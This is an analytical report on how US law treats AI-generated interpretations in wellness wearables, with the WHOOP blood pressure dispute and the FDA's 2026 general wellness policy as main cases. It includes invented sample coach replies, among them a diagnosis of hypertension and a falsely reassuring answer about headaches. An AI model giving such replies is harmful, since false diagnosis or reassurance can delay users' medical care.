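# Regulating AI-generated interpretations in consumer wellness devices outside medical oversight

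## What wellness devices tell their users, and who checks it

Consumer wellness devices are watches, rings and wristbands that record signals from the body, mostly pulse and movement, and send them to a phone app. The app turns the signals into figures for sleep, exercise, stress and general health. For years these apps showed only numbers and graphs. Several large makers now add generated interpretations, which are statements written by software rather than a clinician about what a user's readings mean or what to do about them.

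Makers sell most of these functions as wellness features, meant for fitness, sleep, stress or general health and not for any disease. Medical device law mostly does not apply to features sold this way.

### From sensor to sentence

A small lamp on the underside of the watch shines light into the skin, and a detector beside it measures the light that returns. Each heartbeat pushes more blood through the wrist, and the blood absorbs more light, so the detector registers a dip. This method is called photoplethysmography, or PPG. A second sensor, the accelerometer, records movement. A loose strap, a swinging arm or the wearer's body can spoil the signal. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026), Google's announcement of its newest health functions, lists body mass index, blood flow to the skin and wrist tattoos among the things that may cause false alarms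 in a function that looks for dangerous drops in blood oxygen.

Software then converts the signal into an estimate, and some estimates require much more inference than others. Heart rate requires little, since the software only has to count the dips. Sleep stage requires more, because sleep laboratories define the stages largely by brain activity, while a wrist device measures pulse and movement. Blood pressure is harder still. Most watches have no inflatable cuff, so the software infers pressure from the pulse wave, using patterns a model has learned from other people's data. It can fail for anyone who differs from those people. Thng also writes that Google's sensor model can "fill in the blanks" when the device misses a beat or captures incomplete data. This is sensible engineering, but part of a figure may then come from the model instead of a measurement at the wrist.

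Many apps combine several estimates into a score for recovery, readiness or stress. The company chooses which estimates to include and how to weight them. Validation means testing an output against an accepted reference in people like those who will use it. There is little to test these scores against, because a person has no true recovery score in the way that they have a true heart rate.

The last step is producing the text, which can be done in two ways. With a fixed template, an employee writes a sentence with blanks for the numbers and sets a rule for when it appears. The company can list every sentence the app can show and have a doctor read them all before release. Templates still go wrong when a threshold is badly chosen or when advice that suits most users doesn't suit a particular one. But they go wrong in the same way each time, so someone can find and fix the fault.

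A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, composes new text for each user and each question. WHOOP, which makes a screenless wristband, says on its user forum that algorithms turn raw signals into metrics such as sleep stages, and that when a user asks something, the coach first identifies the topic and the timeframe. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) explains that Google splits the job among three pieces of software, one for conversation, one for data analysis and one for expert knowledge. Each step can introduce errors. The software may retrieve data from the wrong week, miscalculate an average, or apply a general medical fact to a person it does not fit. It may also answer the same question differently on different days. No doctor can review every answer in advance, because the software writes each one only when a user asks. The company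 can only test a sample of questions and hope that the rest resemble it.

Errors from the early steps carry through to the text, where they are hard to see. A blood pressure reading of "134/86" looks the same on a screen whether it came from a cuff or was inferred from the shape of a pulse wave.

### The main products in late 2026

Google began releasing its Health Coach worldwide on 19 May 2026, as part of a $9.99-a-month or $99-a-year subscription. The coach runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google says it draws on fitness and sleep metrics, nutrition, menstrual cycle, location, local weather and, in the United States, medical records. Users can ask it questions at any time, and it also sends unprompted advice. Google evaluates it against an internal framework called SHARP (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization) and consulted a panel of clinicians.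 The launch announcement includes no results from that evaluation.

Oura, which makes a sensor ring, offers Oura Advisor, which combines the company's health-sensing algorithms with a large language model. Advisor answers questions about sleep, activity, readiness and resilience, and in April 2026 Oura added its own language model for women's health. By July, the answers could also draw on the user's diagnosed conditions, medications, lab results and allergies, according to Oura's statement on the website of CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme. Oura states on its help page that the ring is not a medical device and asks users to consult a doctor or other medical professional before changing their medication, nutrition or workouts, which, read literally, would apply to most of Advisor's exercise advice.

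WHOOP built its coach with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In an undated description, WHOOP invites users to chat with the coach "whenever you want, about whatever you want", and says the coach combines round-the-clock body data with what users have shared about their goals and routines. Given such a broad invitation, users will almost certainly ask about symptoms.

Samsung's Galaxy Watch can take a blood pressure reading on demand, but the user has to calibrate it every month against an actual blood pressure monitor, according to Mehta (2026) in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*. A company no longer needs its own sensor to enter this market. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can read data from Apple Health and supported medical records and send updates based on them, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*.

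Many people need help understanding their health data. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* (Boxall, 2026) cites a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had at some point looked at their health data and not understood it. More than 60% searched online for answers and 28% consulted a medical professional. Boxall gives the first figure as a share of everyone polled, but it may be a share of device users only, since the hospital that published the poll put device users at nearly half of adults. Oura reports that 60% of the members who tried Advisor in testing agreed that it helped them understand metrics or concepts they had not fully grasped. This figure measures whether customers keen enough to test a new function felt they understood, and a fluent wrong answer could produce the same feeling. People who cannot interpret their data are also poorly placed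 to notice mistakes in an explanation of it.

### Blood Pressure Trends and its small print

Google's Blood Pressure Trends combines every link of the chain in one product. Google announced it on 12 August 2026 as part of a suite called Health Guardian. *Our new health and safety tools are live* (Weaver, 2026) confirmed the release to owners of the Pixel Watch, Google's smartwatch, on 24 September. *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Health Guardian functions reached the cheaper Fitbit Air band in October. Google requires a paid subscription for them on that band.

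Google's Pixel Watch collects pulse and movement patterns all month, including during sleep, with no cuff and no calibration. A model called WavesFM interprets the rate and shape of the pulse wave. The user receives a single data point on the first day of the next month, according to Engadget's *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure*. 石井 (2026) writes in *Health ガーディアン「血管ストレスレベル」脈拍波形をAIが分析*, a Japanese account of Google's own description, that the monthly report flags any sustained rise the software finds over several weeks. Google suggests responding by changing some habits, checking with a home monitor, or seeing a professional. Subscribers can then ask Health Coach what the result means.

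Android Authority's *Pixel Watch 5 could become your early warning system with Health Guardian* (2026) notes that the watch does not actually measure blood pressure. Google says it trained the technology on more than a billion minutes of data from over 500,000 people and tested it against blood pressure monitors that people wear for 24 hours. Such a comparison can test the watch's estimates, but not what Health Coach writes about them afterwards.

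Thng's footnotes then qualify much of this. Google offers the function for general wellness only. It is not a replacement for a blood pressure monitor and "not a prescreener for hypertension" (high blood pressure). Users should not rely on it to adjust medication, and pregnant users should not use it. For the coach, the footnotes add the instruction "Check responses for accuracy" but don't explain how a person with no cuff and no medical training would do that.

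The marketing gives the opposite impression. On its shop page, *A smarter way to a healthier routine*, Google promises a monthly "reading of your blood pressure trends" and "science-backed" answers to health questions. Thng warns in the main text that six in ten people do not realize when their blood pressure has shifted higher, and that persistent patterns can damage heart and kidney health. A function that watches for a lasting rise and sends people to a cuff or a doctor does much of what a prescreener does, regardless of what the footnote calls it. In Mehta's headline, the watch flags "your risk of hypertension and diabetes", and if a technology journalist understood the launch that way, many buyers probably will too.

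### Why the stated purpose matters more than the sensor

The footnotes matter, even though they don't change how the watch works, because American and European law both start from what the maker presents the product as being for. American law calls this the intended use, and European law calls it the intended purpose. In 2016, the US Congress excluded software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the legal definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. The FDA's general wellness guidance of 6 January 2026 now allows for wearables that estimate blood pressure, under conditions that became more pressing after a public dispute with WHOOP.

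Apple and Google describe similar features differently. Apple tells owners of its watch that it can detect signs of possible hypertension. It says anyone who gets a notification should discuss it with a healthcare provider, and the watch prompts them to take cuff readings over seven days. Google gives nearly the same practical advice, pointing users to a cuff or a professional, but it denies looking for hypertension, so its wording describes a wellness purpose rather than a medical one like Apple's.

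The same thing happens inside a single watch. The Pixel Watch also has Breathing Emergency Detection, which can call an ambulance when a wearer's blood oxygen drops dangerously low and the wearer does not respond. It uses the pulse and movement sensors, among others. Google offers it only in certain European countries and states that the US regulator has not cleared or evaluated it. The feature carries a CE mark, which is Google's declaration that it meets the EU rules that apply to it, though Thng does not name those rules. The same watch offers Blood Pressure Trends as a wellness feature.

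The American policy covers only low-risk products, so an implanted sensor falls outside it whatever purpose its maker gives. For watches and rings, though, purpose usually determines how the product is regulated, and the maker is the first to define that purpose.

Two American agencies and two European laws matter most. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and issued the general wellness policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business conduct, including health claims that lack substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before making a claim. The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), (EU) 2017/745, sets the requirements for products with a medical purpose. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use and its risk, and it can cover software that is not a medical device.

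### The gap

AI-generated interpretations in wellness features may be wrong or harmful, but no one outside the company is required to check them before or after release. Journalists can still try the product, universities can run studies, and the FTC can open a case. Companies can also test their own text, and Google says it does. The lack of required outside checks does not mean the text is usually bad. This gap also excludes functions that have gone through medical device review.

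According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 policy does not specifically address AI-enabled products, and developers and consumers cannot always tell when it covers AI analysis of wearable data.

In practice, the checking falls to the user and perhaps the user's doctor. Boxall showed wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month of appointments, and all of them dismissed it as unreliable. They ran proper tests instead and found nothing wrong. This is one man's experience. The data at least prompted him to seek care, but if a device's message persuades someone to stay at home, a doctor has no chance to correct it.

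### Five test messages

Rules are easier to judge against specific sentences. The five below are invented, though most closely resemble sentences in real apps.

- Message A: "You slept 6 h 10 min, 50 minutes under your average. An earlier night may help." This is the easy case, and a template could produce it. The estimate may be off, but the advice is harmless and mentions no disease. A rule that catches Message A probably catches too much.

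- Message B: "Your estimated blood pressure this morning was 134/86, above your usual range. Take it easy today." The test here is the number, which has the form of a cuff reading. US cardiology guidelines would count 134/86 as stage 1 hypertension if proper measurements kept confirming it. The message names no disease and suggests a quiet day.

- Message C: "Your readings have been outside your usual range for two weeks. Evaluation by a health professional may be helpful." There is no figure and no diagnosis, only a push towards a clinic, and the question is whether that push makes the feature medical. Google already notifies users when a vital sign such as breathing rate leaves their personal range.

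- Message D answers the question "Do I have high blood pressure?" with "Your readings fit stage 1 hypertension. Ask about medication." It names a disease and points to a treatment. On a help page from the coach's preview period, Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, the company states that the coach is not intended to diagnose or treat any condition. Message D tests what such a statement is worth once a language model has written the opposite.

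- Message E answers "I keep getting headaches, should I worry?" with "Your readings are normal for you, so there is nothing to worry about." It contains no diagnosis, no treatment and no clinical number, so a rule that looks for medical words may pass it. It tests for false reassurance, which means telling a person who has a problem that nothing is wrong. "Normal for you" only compares the user with the user's own past, and someone whose blood pressure has been high for years is normal by that measure every day. Many causes of headache would not show up in a watch's readings at all.

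## Deciding whether a feature is a medical device in the United States

A wellness feature can avoid medical device regulation in the United States for two reasons. Either it is not a medical device, or it may be one but the FDA has chosen not to apply the device rules to it. Companies tend to describe both results as "not regulated". But only Congress can change the definition of a device, whereas the FDA can change its enforcement decisions, as it did between July 2025 and June 2026 for one feature of the WHOOP band.

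### What the statute covers

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, and FDA's policy document *General Wellness* (6 January 2026) reproduces the definition. Almost any object can qualify, including an instrument, a machine, an implant, or a part or accessory, if its maker intends it to diagnose "disease or other conditions", to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body.

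Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA judges a product's purpose by the objective intent of the people responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they sell it. A maker's disclaimer is therefore relevant, but a gauge on the screen or a slogan on the website can outweigh it.

The software exclusion of 2016, section 520(o)(1)(B) of the same Act, requires that a function serve a healthy lifestyle and be "unrelated" to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating any disease or condition. An app that encourages walking to lower the risk of diabetes clearly promotes a healthy lifestyle, but is hard to call unrelated to preventing a disease. The exclusion applies only to software, so it does not cover the watch the software runs on.

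In many of the remaining cases, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it announces that it will not apply rules that may legally cover a product. The Congressional Research Service sorts low-risk wellness products as follows.

| What the maker sells it for | Software | Watch, ring or other hardware |
|---|---|---|
| General health or a healthy lifestyle, with no link to disease | Not a device, by statute | Enforcement discretion |
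| Healthy habits that may lower the risk or impact of a chronic disease | Enforcement discretion | Enforcement discretion |

Three of the four cells depend on a document that the FDA can rewrite. In it, the agency says that the policy gives nobody any rights and does not bind the agency. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA issued the 2026 version as final guidance with no formal comment period. The FDA also says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to find out whether they are devices, so in practice a company may never learn whether the law exempts its feature or the agency merely tolerates it.

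The policy is now in its third version. The FDA published the first in July 2016, a few months before Congress passed the software exclusion, and revised it in September 2019 to reflect the new law. Neither version made clear which bodily measurements a wellness product could report. According to Covington, the FDA accepted blood oxygen as a possible wellness measurement but required clearance for blood pressure monitors and continuous glucose monitors, even when companies sold the glucose monitors for wellness. Clearance, also called a 510(k) after a section of the Act, means the FDA has agreed that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

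### Wellness purposes and low risk

The policy covers a product only if its maker intends it solely for wellness and it poses a low risk. The FDA accepts two kinds of wellness purpose.

One kind of wellness claim makes no mention of disease and covers weight, fitness, relaxation and stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function. The FDA is not strict about the science behind these claims, and its examples include enhancing the flow of qi "energy". Tracking sleep trends and logging exercise fit this category, but claims to treat obesity or an anxiety disorder do not.

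The other kind of purpose can name a chronic disease, but only if the product promotes, tracks or encourages healthy choices, and peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional bodies support the link between those choices and the disease. The FDA also requires the maker to say that the choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease, or "may help living well with" it. For example, an app can encourage exercise by saying that it may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, but it can't offer to find out whether the user has high blood pressure.

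The policy also excludes products because of their risk, namely those that pierce the skin or a mucous membrane, are implanted, or use a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also recommends asking whether it already actively regulates products of the same type.

The FDA's examples of products that are too risky are sunlamps for tanning, implants, skin lasers, electrical stimulation of the nerves and a fitness test that draws blood from a vein. All of them can injure the body directly. The agency's examples rarely address the risk of wrong information. In one example, the FDA concedes that recording exercise carries risks "such as inaccuracy", then concludes that without disease claims the technology needs no specific controls. This reasoning is odd because, although a maker's claims affect how far people trust a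 reading, a badly wrong reading can mislead them whatever the maker claims.

*General Wellness or Medical Device?* (Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues, 2026) lists "informational and behavioral safety risks" among four main gaps in the policy. Nearly all the safety risks of generated interpretations fall within this gap, because the interpretations cannot directly cause physical injuries such as burns or cuts.

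### The added rules for sensors

Covington notes that all the changes made in 2026 concern sensors, and wearables in particular. The FDA now says it "may consider" a product to be a wellness product even if it estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability, provided that the maker intends those outputs solely for wellness and the product meets six conditions:

1. It is non-invasive and nobody implants it.
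2. It involves no technology or intervention that may endanger people in the absence of specific regulatory controls.
3. The maker does not intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease or condition.
4. The maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved.
5. Nothing in its claims, functions or outputs prompts or guides "specific clinical action or medical management".
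6. It shows no values that "mimic those used clinically", unless the maker has validated them.

A product that meets all six criteria may display values, ranges, trends and baselines, and may put them in the context of sleep, activity, stress, recovery and similar factors. Much of the text in wellness apps is of this kind.

The FDA then lists five things that disqualify a product wherever they appear, whether in the labelling, the advertising, the user interface or the way the product works:

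1. References to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds.
2. Alerts or prompts that recommend or require a specific clinical action.
3. Treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical care.
4. Claims of clinical accuracy, equivalence or "medical grade", or claims to replace an authorized device.
5. Statements of purpose that target diagnosis, screening, monitoring or management of a disease.

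Google's footnote that Blood Pressure Trends is "not a prescreener for hypertension" appears to address the last item. The inclusion of the user interface matters more for generated text, because a sentence in the app can disqualify a product just as a sentence in an advertisement can.

The FDA lets an app suggest that seeing a professional "may be helpful" if a reading falls outside the range suited to wellness use, even though the ban on prompting clinical action, taken strictly, would rule this out. The notice must not name a disease or condition, call the output abnormal, pathological or diagnostic, or include a clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Such notices also must not amount to ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

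Covington doubts that anyone can easily write a notice telling people that a reading is outside the proper range without implying that it is abnormal. The FDA also does not define "ranges appropriate for general wellness use", so each maker picks its own.

Three worked examples show how the FDA decides what qualifies as a general wellness product. In Example 7, a wristband for activity and recovery reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, measuring the last two with a standard optical sensor. It qualifies, "provided the product has validated values for blood pressure", but would not if claims about any of its functions implied medical use. Read literally, that last condition would exclude every watch that pairs wellness features with a cleared heart-rhythm function. WHOOP's band has such a function, yet the FDA eventually accepted its blood pressure feature, so the agency presumably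 judges each function separately.

Example 8 is a glucose sensor that uses tiny needles. Its maker sells it for learning how the body responds to food and tells people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts the purpose but excludes the product because the needles break the skin. Example 9, a wearable for elite athletes, estimates electrolyte balance, lactate and haemoglobin. It qualifies if the maker labels it for fitness only, disclaims diagnosis and has validated the values. Clinical blood tests routinely measure haemoglobin, so the kind of measurement matters much less here than the maker's claims about it.

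### Weak points in the wording

Much now depends on the word "validated", which the FDA explains only with two examples in parentheses, "manufacturer testing" and "peer-reviewed clinical literature". It does not say how many people a maker must test, which reference method it must use, how large an error is acceptable, or whether the sample must include people with high blood pressure. Nothing in the text prevents a company from testing its product on a few dozen healthy employees, accepting a large margin of error and calling the result validated. The policy does not require the company to publish the test or send it to the agency.

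Sullivan and colleagues list the lack of minimum standards as the first of their four gaps. Other sources of a standard are also limited. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, the day after issuing the policy. *Waking up to wearables*, an article for family doctors, reports that international work to adapt the existing validation standards to wearable blood pressure devices is well advanced but not finished.

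Covington also finds it odd that a maker must validate a blood pressure figure to show it, but loses its product's wellness status if it claims clinical accuracy. The FDA presumably wants to keep consumers from mistaking a wristband for a medical monitor. But this makes it hard for companies to tell buyers about good studies and gives them an excuse not to disclose poor ones.

The rules on naming diseases also conflict. The FDA's sample claims include a calorie tracker that "may help living well with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes", but a few paragraphs later the FDA says that a reference to a specific disease disqualifies a product. This ban appears in the part about products with sensors, but applying it only to them may not resolve the conflict. The FDA writes simply "Products", and another of its approved samples names type 2 diabetes while tracking activity and sleep, which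 usually requires a sensor. A cautious company will keep disease names out of any feature that takes measurements from the body.

A product that satisfies every condition still has no FDA endorsement. The FDA states that a product can come under the policy without anyone having shown that it is safe or that it works. A maker's claim that its feature meets FDA wellness guidelines may therefore be true, but it is not evidence that the feature works.

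### Duties that fall away

For products within the policy, the FDA does not intend to check compliance with any of the main device rules. Makers need not register with the agency, list the product or notify the agency before starting to sell it. The FDA will also not check compliance with the device rules on labelling or the quality system rules, which govern how a company designs, tests and corrects a device.

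It also waives medical device reporting, the duty to tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. This waiver has the greatest effect because reports of harm would be the natural way to check the FDA's judgment that these products are low risk. Users can still complain to the agency, but a company that receives complaints about false reassurance has no duty under this system to pass them on.

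The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees the safety of ordinary household goods, is only a limited backstop for wellness products. The FDA says in a footnote that it may consult the commission about who has jurisdiction over a wellness product. The FDA adds that if the product meets the definition of a device, the Consumer Product Safety Act generally excludes it from the commission's authority over consumer products, although both agencies may have powers over certain devices under other statutes.

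The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can therefore have jurisdiction over a product that is not a device, but generally not over one that is legally a device, even if the FDA has announced that it won't enforce the device rules against it. Because the FDA does not intend to examine which products are devices, nobody may have determined which agency is responsible for a given product. The two agencies could probably settle this quickly for an overheating battery. The answer may matter little for a misleading sentence on a screen, since the CPSC mostly deals with physical hazards and would have to decide whether bad advice is one.

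### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025. After a single calibration with an ordinary cuff, the band estimated the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep. The app showed the result on a green, yellow and orange gauge. WHOOP's website gave the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights".

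FDA staff met WHOOP on 15 and 27 May and repeatedly told the company that the feature was a medical device. WHOOP replied in a letter of 2 June that the feature was not for diagnosis and that the 2016 software exclusion covered it, and the company kept selling the feature.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, threatened seizure, an injunction and fines over a feature that estimates blood pressure. It argued mainly that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a product that does it is for diagnosis whatever its maker says. The FDA pointed out that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned hypertension. In its view, neither disclaimers nor giving a daily range with a midpoint instead of an instant reading changed the product's purpose. The FDA also said it had evidence of people using the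 feature to monitor their hypertension.

It supported the argument with WHOOP's own words and design. The coloured gauge marked out a target range, and the company had written that higher blood pressure "may be an indicator of poor sleep". WHOOP had also conceded that researchers have done little work on how blood pressure affects sleep, recovery or performance and do not understand these effects well, yet it sold the blood pressure reading as a guide to all three.

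The FDA added that the feature would fail even if its purpose were pure wellness, because estimating blood pressure is not low risk. According to the letter, a falsely low reading from the band could reassure someone with hypertension. If the doctor's cuff shows a high reading at the next appointment, the doctor may attribute it to nerves at the clinic because the readings from home were normal. Treatment could then come late or not at all, while the condition, which often has no symptoms, continues to damage the heart, brain and kidneys.

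WHOOP replied publicly in *Why WHOOP Stands Behind Blood Pressure Insights*, calling Blood Pressure Insights a wellness feature like heart rate variability tracking. The company said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings, and that the FDA had not questioned its accuracy. The last claim is true, but the FDA did not address accuracy at all in its letter. The agency objected that WHOOP had never submitted the evidence for review.

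In its August 2025 statement, *We stand by our Blood Pressure Insights feature*, WHOOP relied on disclaimers during set-up and in the app. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, complained of "regulatory overreach" and said more than 50 other markets had received the feature favourably, according to Athletech News' *FDA warns Whoop on blood pressure, CEO says not backing down*. On 14 August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not disable the feature.

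The FDA had sent a similar letter in October 2021 to Owlet, which sold a sock that tracked babies' blood oxygen and pulse and alerted parents when readings left preset "safe" zones. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* recounts that Owlet later obtained authorization for several of its products. WHOOP instead held out, and the policy later changed.

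The FDA issued the new policy on 6 January 2026, and its Example 7 describes a product very similar to WHOOP's. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said on television that day that companies whose device or software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation. Two days later, however, Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) argued that the FDA remained strict and had written the new conditions to exclude WHOOP's case. The consultancy's argument is reasonable for the feature as first marketed, because "medical-grade" is now on the list of disqualifiers.

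FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, ended the matter. Citing WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, together with the new policy, the agency wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the product "as modified". It added that the letter does not apply to any other product or feature, or to any further modification of this one. A competitor with a similar feature can therefore point to the policy, but not to this letter. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, and other journalists fairly reported that the FDA had dropped the case. The agency did so by using its discretion, without saying that the feature is not a device or withdrawing the "inherently associated" argument.

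The FDA did not list the changes. A WHOOP spokesperson called them "purely visual" and said they did not interfere with the feature's benefits, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. If so, the feature went from an unlawful medical device to an acceptable wellness feature through a new policy and a redesigned screen, with the same sensor and the same estimate. SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature* quotes Ahmed as saying that many experts had told the company its only way forward was to remove the feature, but WHOOP was able to keep it.

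### Who had the better argument

Lawyers criticized the warning letter within days. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, argued that it overturned the settled rule that a maker's claims determine whether its product is a medical device. The FDA has separate categories for oximeters sold for sport or wellness, although blood oxygen is plainly associated with lung disease, and wearables have long warned people about high or low heart rates without FDA review. Karow, in *WHOOP, There It Is*, made the same point with bathroom scales, which nobody treats as devices for diagnosing obesity. Mondaq's *FDA warning letter reminds industry that wellness claims only go so far* raised the possibility that companies would claim a First Amendment right to market such products as wellness goods if their claims are true.

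These examples succeed as an attack on "inherently associated". Nearly every vital sign has some link to a disease, so a rule that broad would leave little of the exclusion that Congress wrote. The examples are weaker against the FDA's argument about risk. People can easily check a scale and can usually see roughly what they weigh, but they can't feel a blood pressure of 150. Gonzalez and colleagues answer that a wrong oxygen or heart rate reading could also have serious consequences, but that shows only that the FDA had been inconsistent, not that blood pressure estimates are safe.

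WHOOP also had critics. Karow, a consultant to device companies, thought the phrase "medical-grade" had probably decided the matter against the company, and that WHOOP could have settled it in May by dropping the phrase. She also noted that WHOOP sold the feature only in its most expensive membership, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared, so that customers would see it as medical while the company told the FDA it was not. Ian Kronish, who co-directs Columbia University's Hypertension Center, saw a big opportunity in wearables but worried about accuracy and welcomed the FDA's involvement, according to Marathon Handbook's *FDA Warns Whoop Over Blood Pressure Tool*.

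Since January, most complaints have been about the opposite problem. In *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), Honigman expects companies that went through review for comparable products to be frustrated. The FDA cleared Aktiia's cuffless blood pressure monitor, the first cleared for sale without a prescription, in the same month that it warned WHOOP. Sullivan and colleagues fear a two-tier market that confuses consumers and makes it harder for doctors to use wearable data.

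John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, fears a "regulatory gray zone" (Craven, 2026, *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*). He thinks personalized dashboards look medically validated to people who don't know the rules. He compares them to dietary supplements, which since 1994 have carried claims such as improving memory alongside a mandatory disclaimer (Henry, *It’s time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*). Studies suggest that despite the disclaimer, consumers may still believe the claims are backed by proof that does not exist.

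Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal JAMA, is more comfortable with the present system. He calls the combined oversight of the FDA and the FTC "meaningful but limited" and wants strict rules only where the public clearly needs them. He points out that low-risk wellness software is not a medical device under current law, so the FDA could not regulate it as one. That is right for software with no link to disease, but it doesn't settle whether a blood pressure estimate is a medical device.

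Nobody has properly answered the FDA's July 2025 argument about risk. A falsely low reading can still keep someone from treatment, and the policy that followed six months later addresses that danger only by requiring validated values, without defining "validated".

### Messages A, B and C under the test

Message A reports 6 hours 10 minutes of sleep and suggests going to bed earlier. The FDA lists tracking sleep trends as a wellness claim, and the message has no link to any disease, so by statute the software that produces it is not a device. The watch itself is hardware and relies on enforcement discretion, which is unlikely to be withdrawn in this case. The answer would change if the company advertised the feature as a way to spot insomnia or sleep apnoea, even if the message stayed the same.

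Message B is a closer call. "134/86" mimics a value used clinically, so the maker needs to have validated it. "Above your usual range" compares the reading with the user's own baseline and states no diagnostic threshold. Karow makes the same distinction between "higher" blood pressure, which describes a change, and "high" blood pressure, which describes a condition. "Take it easy today" is ordinary lifestyle advice and probably not a "specific clinical action". If the values are validated and the marketing avoids medical claims, Message B fits Example 7 and the FDA will not act against it. In July 2025 the agency would have treated the feature behind it as an unapproved device.

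The FDA placed WHOOP's closest equivalent to Message B under enforcement discretion, so a company would be unwise to assume that Message B is not a device at all. Small additions could also disqualify Message B from the FDA's new policy. A line across the chart at 130 would be a diagnostic threshold. Colouring the number orange is harder to judge, because the FDA objected to WHOOP's coloured gauge in 2025 but, as Karow notes, did not mention colour in the new policy. Without validation, the feature loses the policy's protection and most likely needs clearance, though someone would have to alert the FDA to the problem.

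Message C, the two-week notice that points the user to a professional, follows the FDA's permitted wording almost phrase for phrase. It names no condition, gives no threshold and avoids the word "abnormal". It is acceptable as a single notice, but if the app sent it every morning until the user saw a doctor, it would begin to look like the ongoing monitoring that the FDA rules out. Apple's hypertension notification, which names the disease, went through FDA clearance, and Innolitics warns that it still does not count as a wellness feature under the new policy.

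Message C also doesn't match the policy, because the FDA refers to readings outside "ranges appropriate for general wellness use", which suggests a range for people in general, while Message C uses the user's own. A rise from low to middling blood pressure might therefore trigger the notice, while pressure that has long been high would not. Message E's "normal for you" has the same weakness. A maker could fix this by adding a hidden, fixed upper limit, but if that limit were the clinical one, the product would be running something very close to a screening test, and screening puts a product outside the policy.

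## Applying the US test to text written on the spot

Someone at a company could have written Messages A, B and C in advance, and a lawyer could have checked them against the FDA's conditions before release. A language model wrote Messages D and E in reply to questions. The US test depends on the maker's purpose, but the maker of an AI coach has never seen the sentence the model wrote, may have instructed the model not to write anything like it, and may never find out that a user received it.

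Such a sentence can be evidence that the coach's intended use is medical. Even if it isn't enough to prove that, it can also break the conditions of the general wellness policy, and the coach would then lose the FDA's enforcement discretion.

### Whether a generated sentence shows intent

Under 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*), evidence of a maker's intent includes its "expressions" and the product's "design or composition". It can also include people using the product, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose for which the maker neither labels nor advertises it.

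A company can argue that a stray sentence is not one of its expressions. No employee wrote or approved it, and if the company told the model never to diagnose, the sentence contradicts what the company meant. On this view, Message D is a defect, like a bathroom scale that reads ten kilos too high, and a defect doesn't change what a product is for. The company can also point to general chatbots, which will discuss hypertension with anyone who asks. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, which would be hard to explain if a single diagnostic sentence could turn software into a device.

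The rest of the regulation favours the FDA. In explaining its revision of the rule, the agency rejected the view that only promotional claims count as evidence of intended use (Federal Register, 2021). One of its examples is a stent that the maker has sized for a different use from the one it states. A comparable case would be a company that builds a coach by connecting a language model to blood pressure estimates and letting users type whatever they like. If that coach regularly answers "Do I have high blood pressure?" with a diagnosis, the product diagnoses by design, even if the model chose the words.

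Disclaimers carry limited weight in the cases the FDA cites. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption". The judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable person, given all the relevant information, would conclude the seller intended, and the jury convicted. In another case, a manufacturer denied intending its gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them solely for that purpose, and the court held that the gloves were devices.

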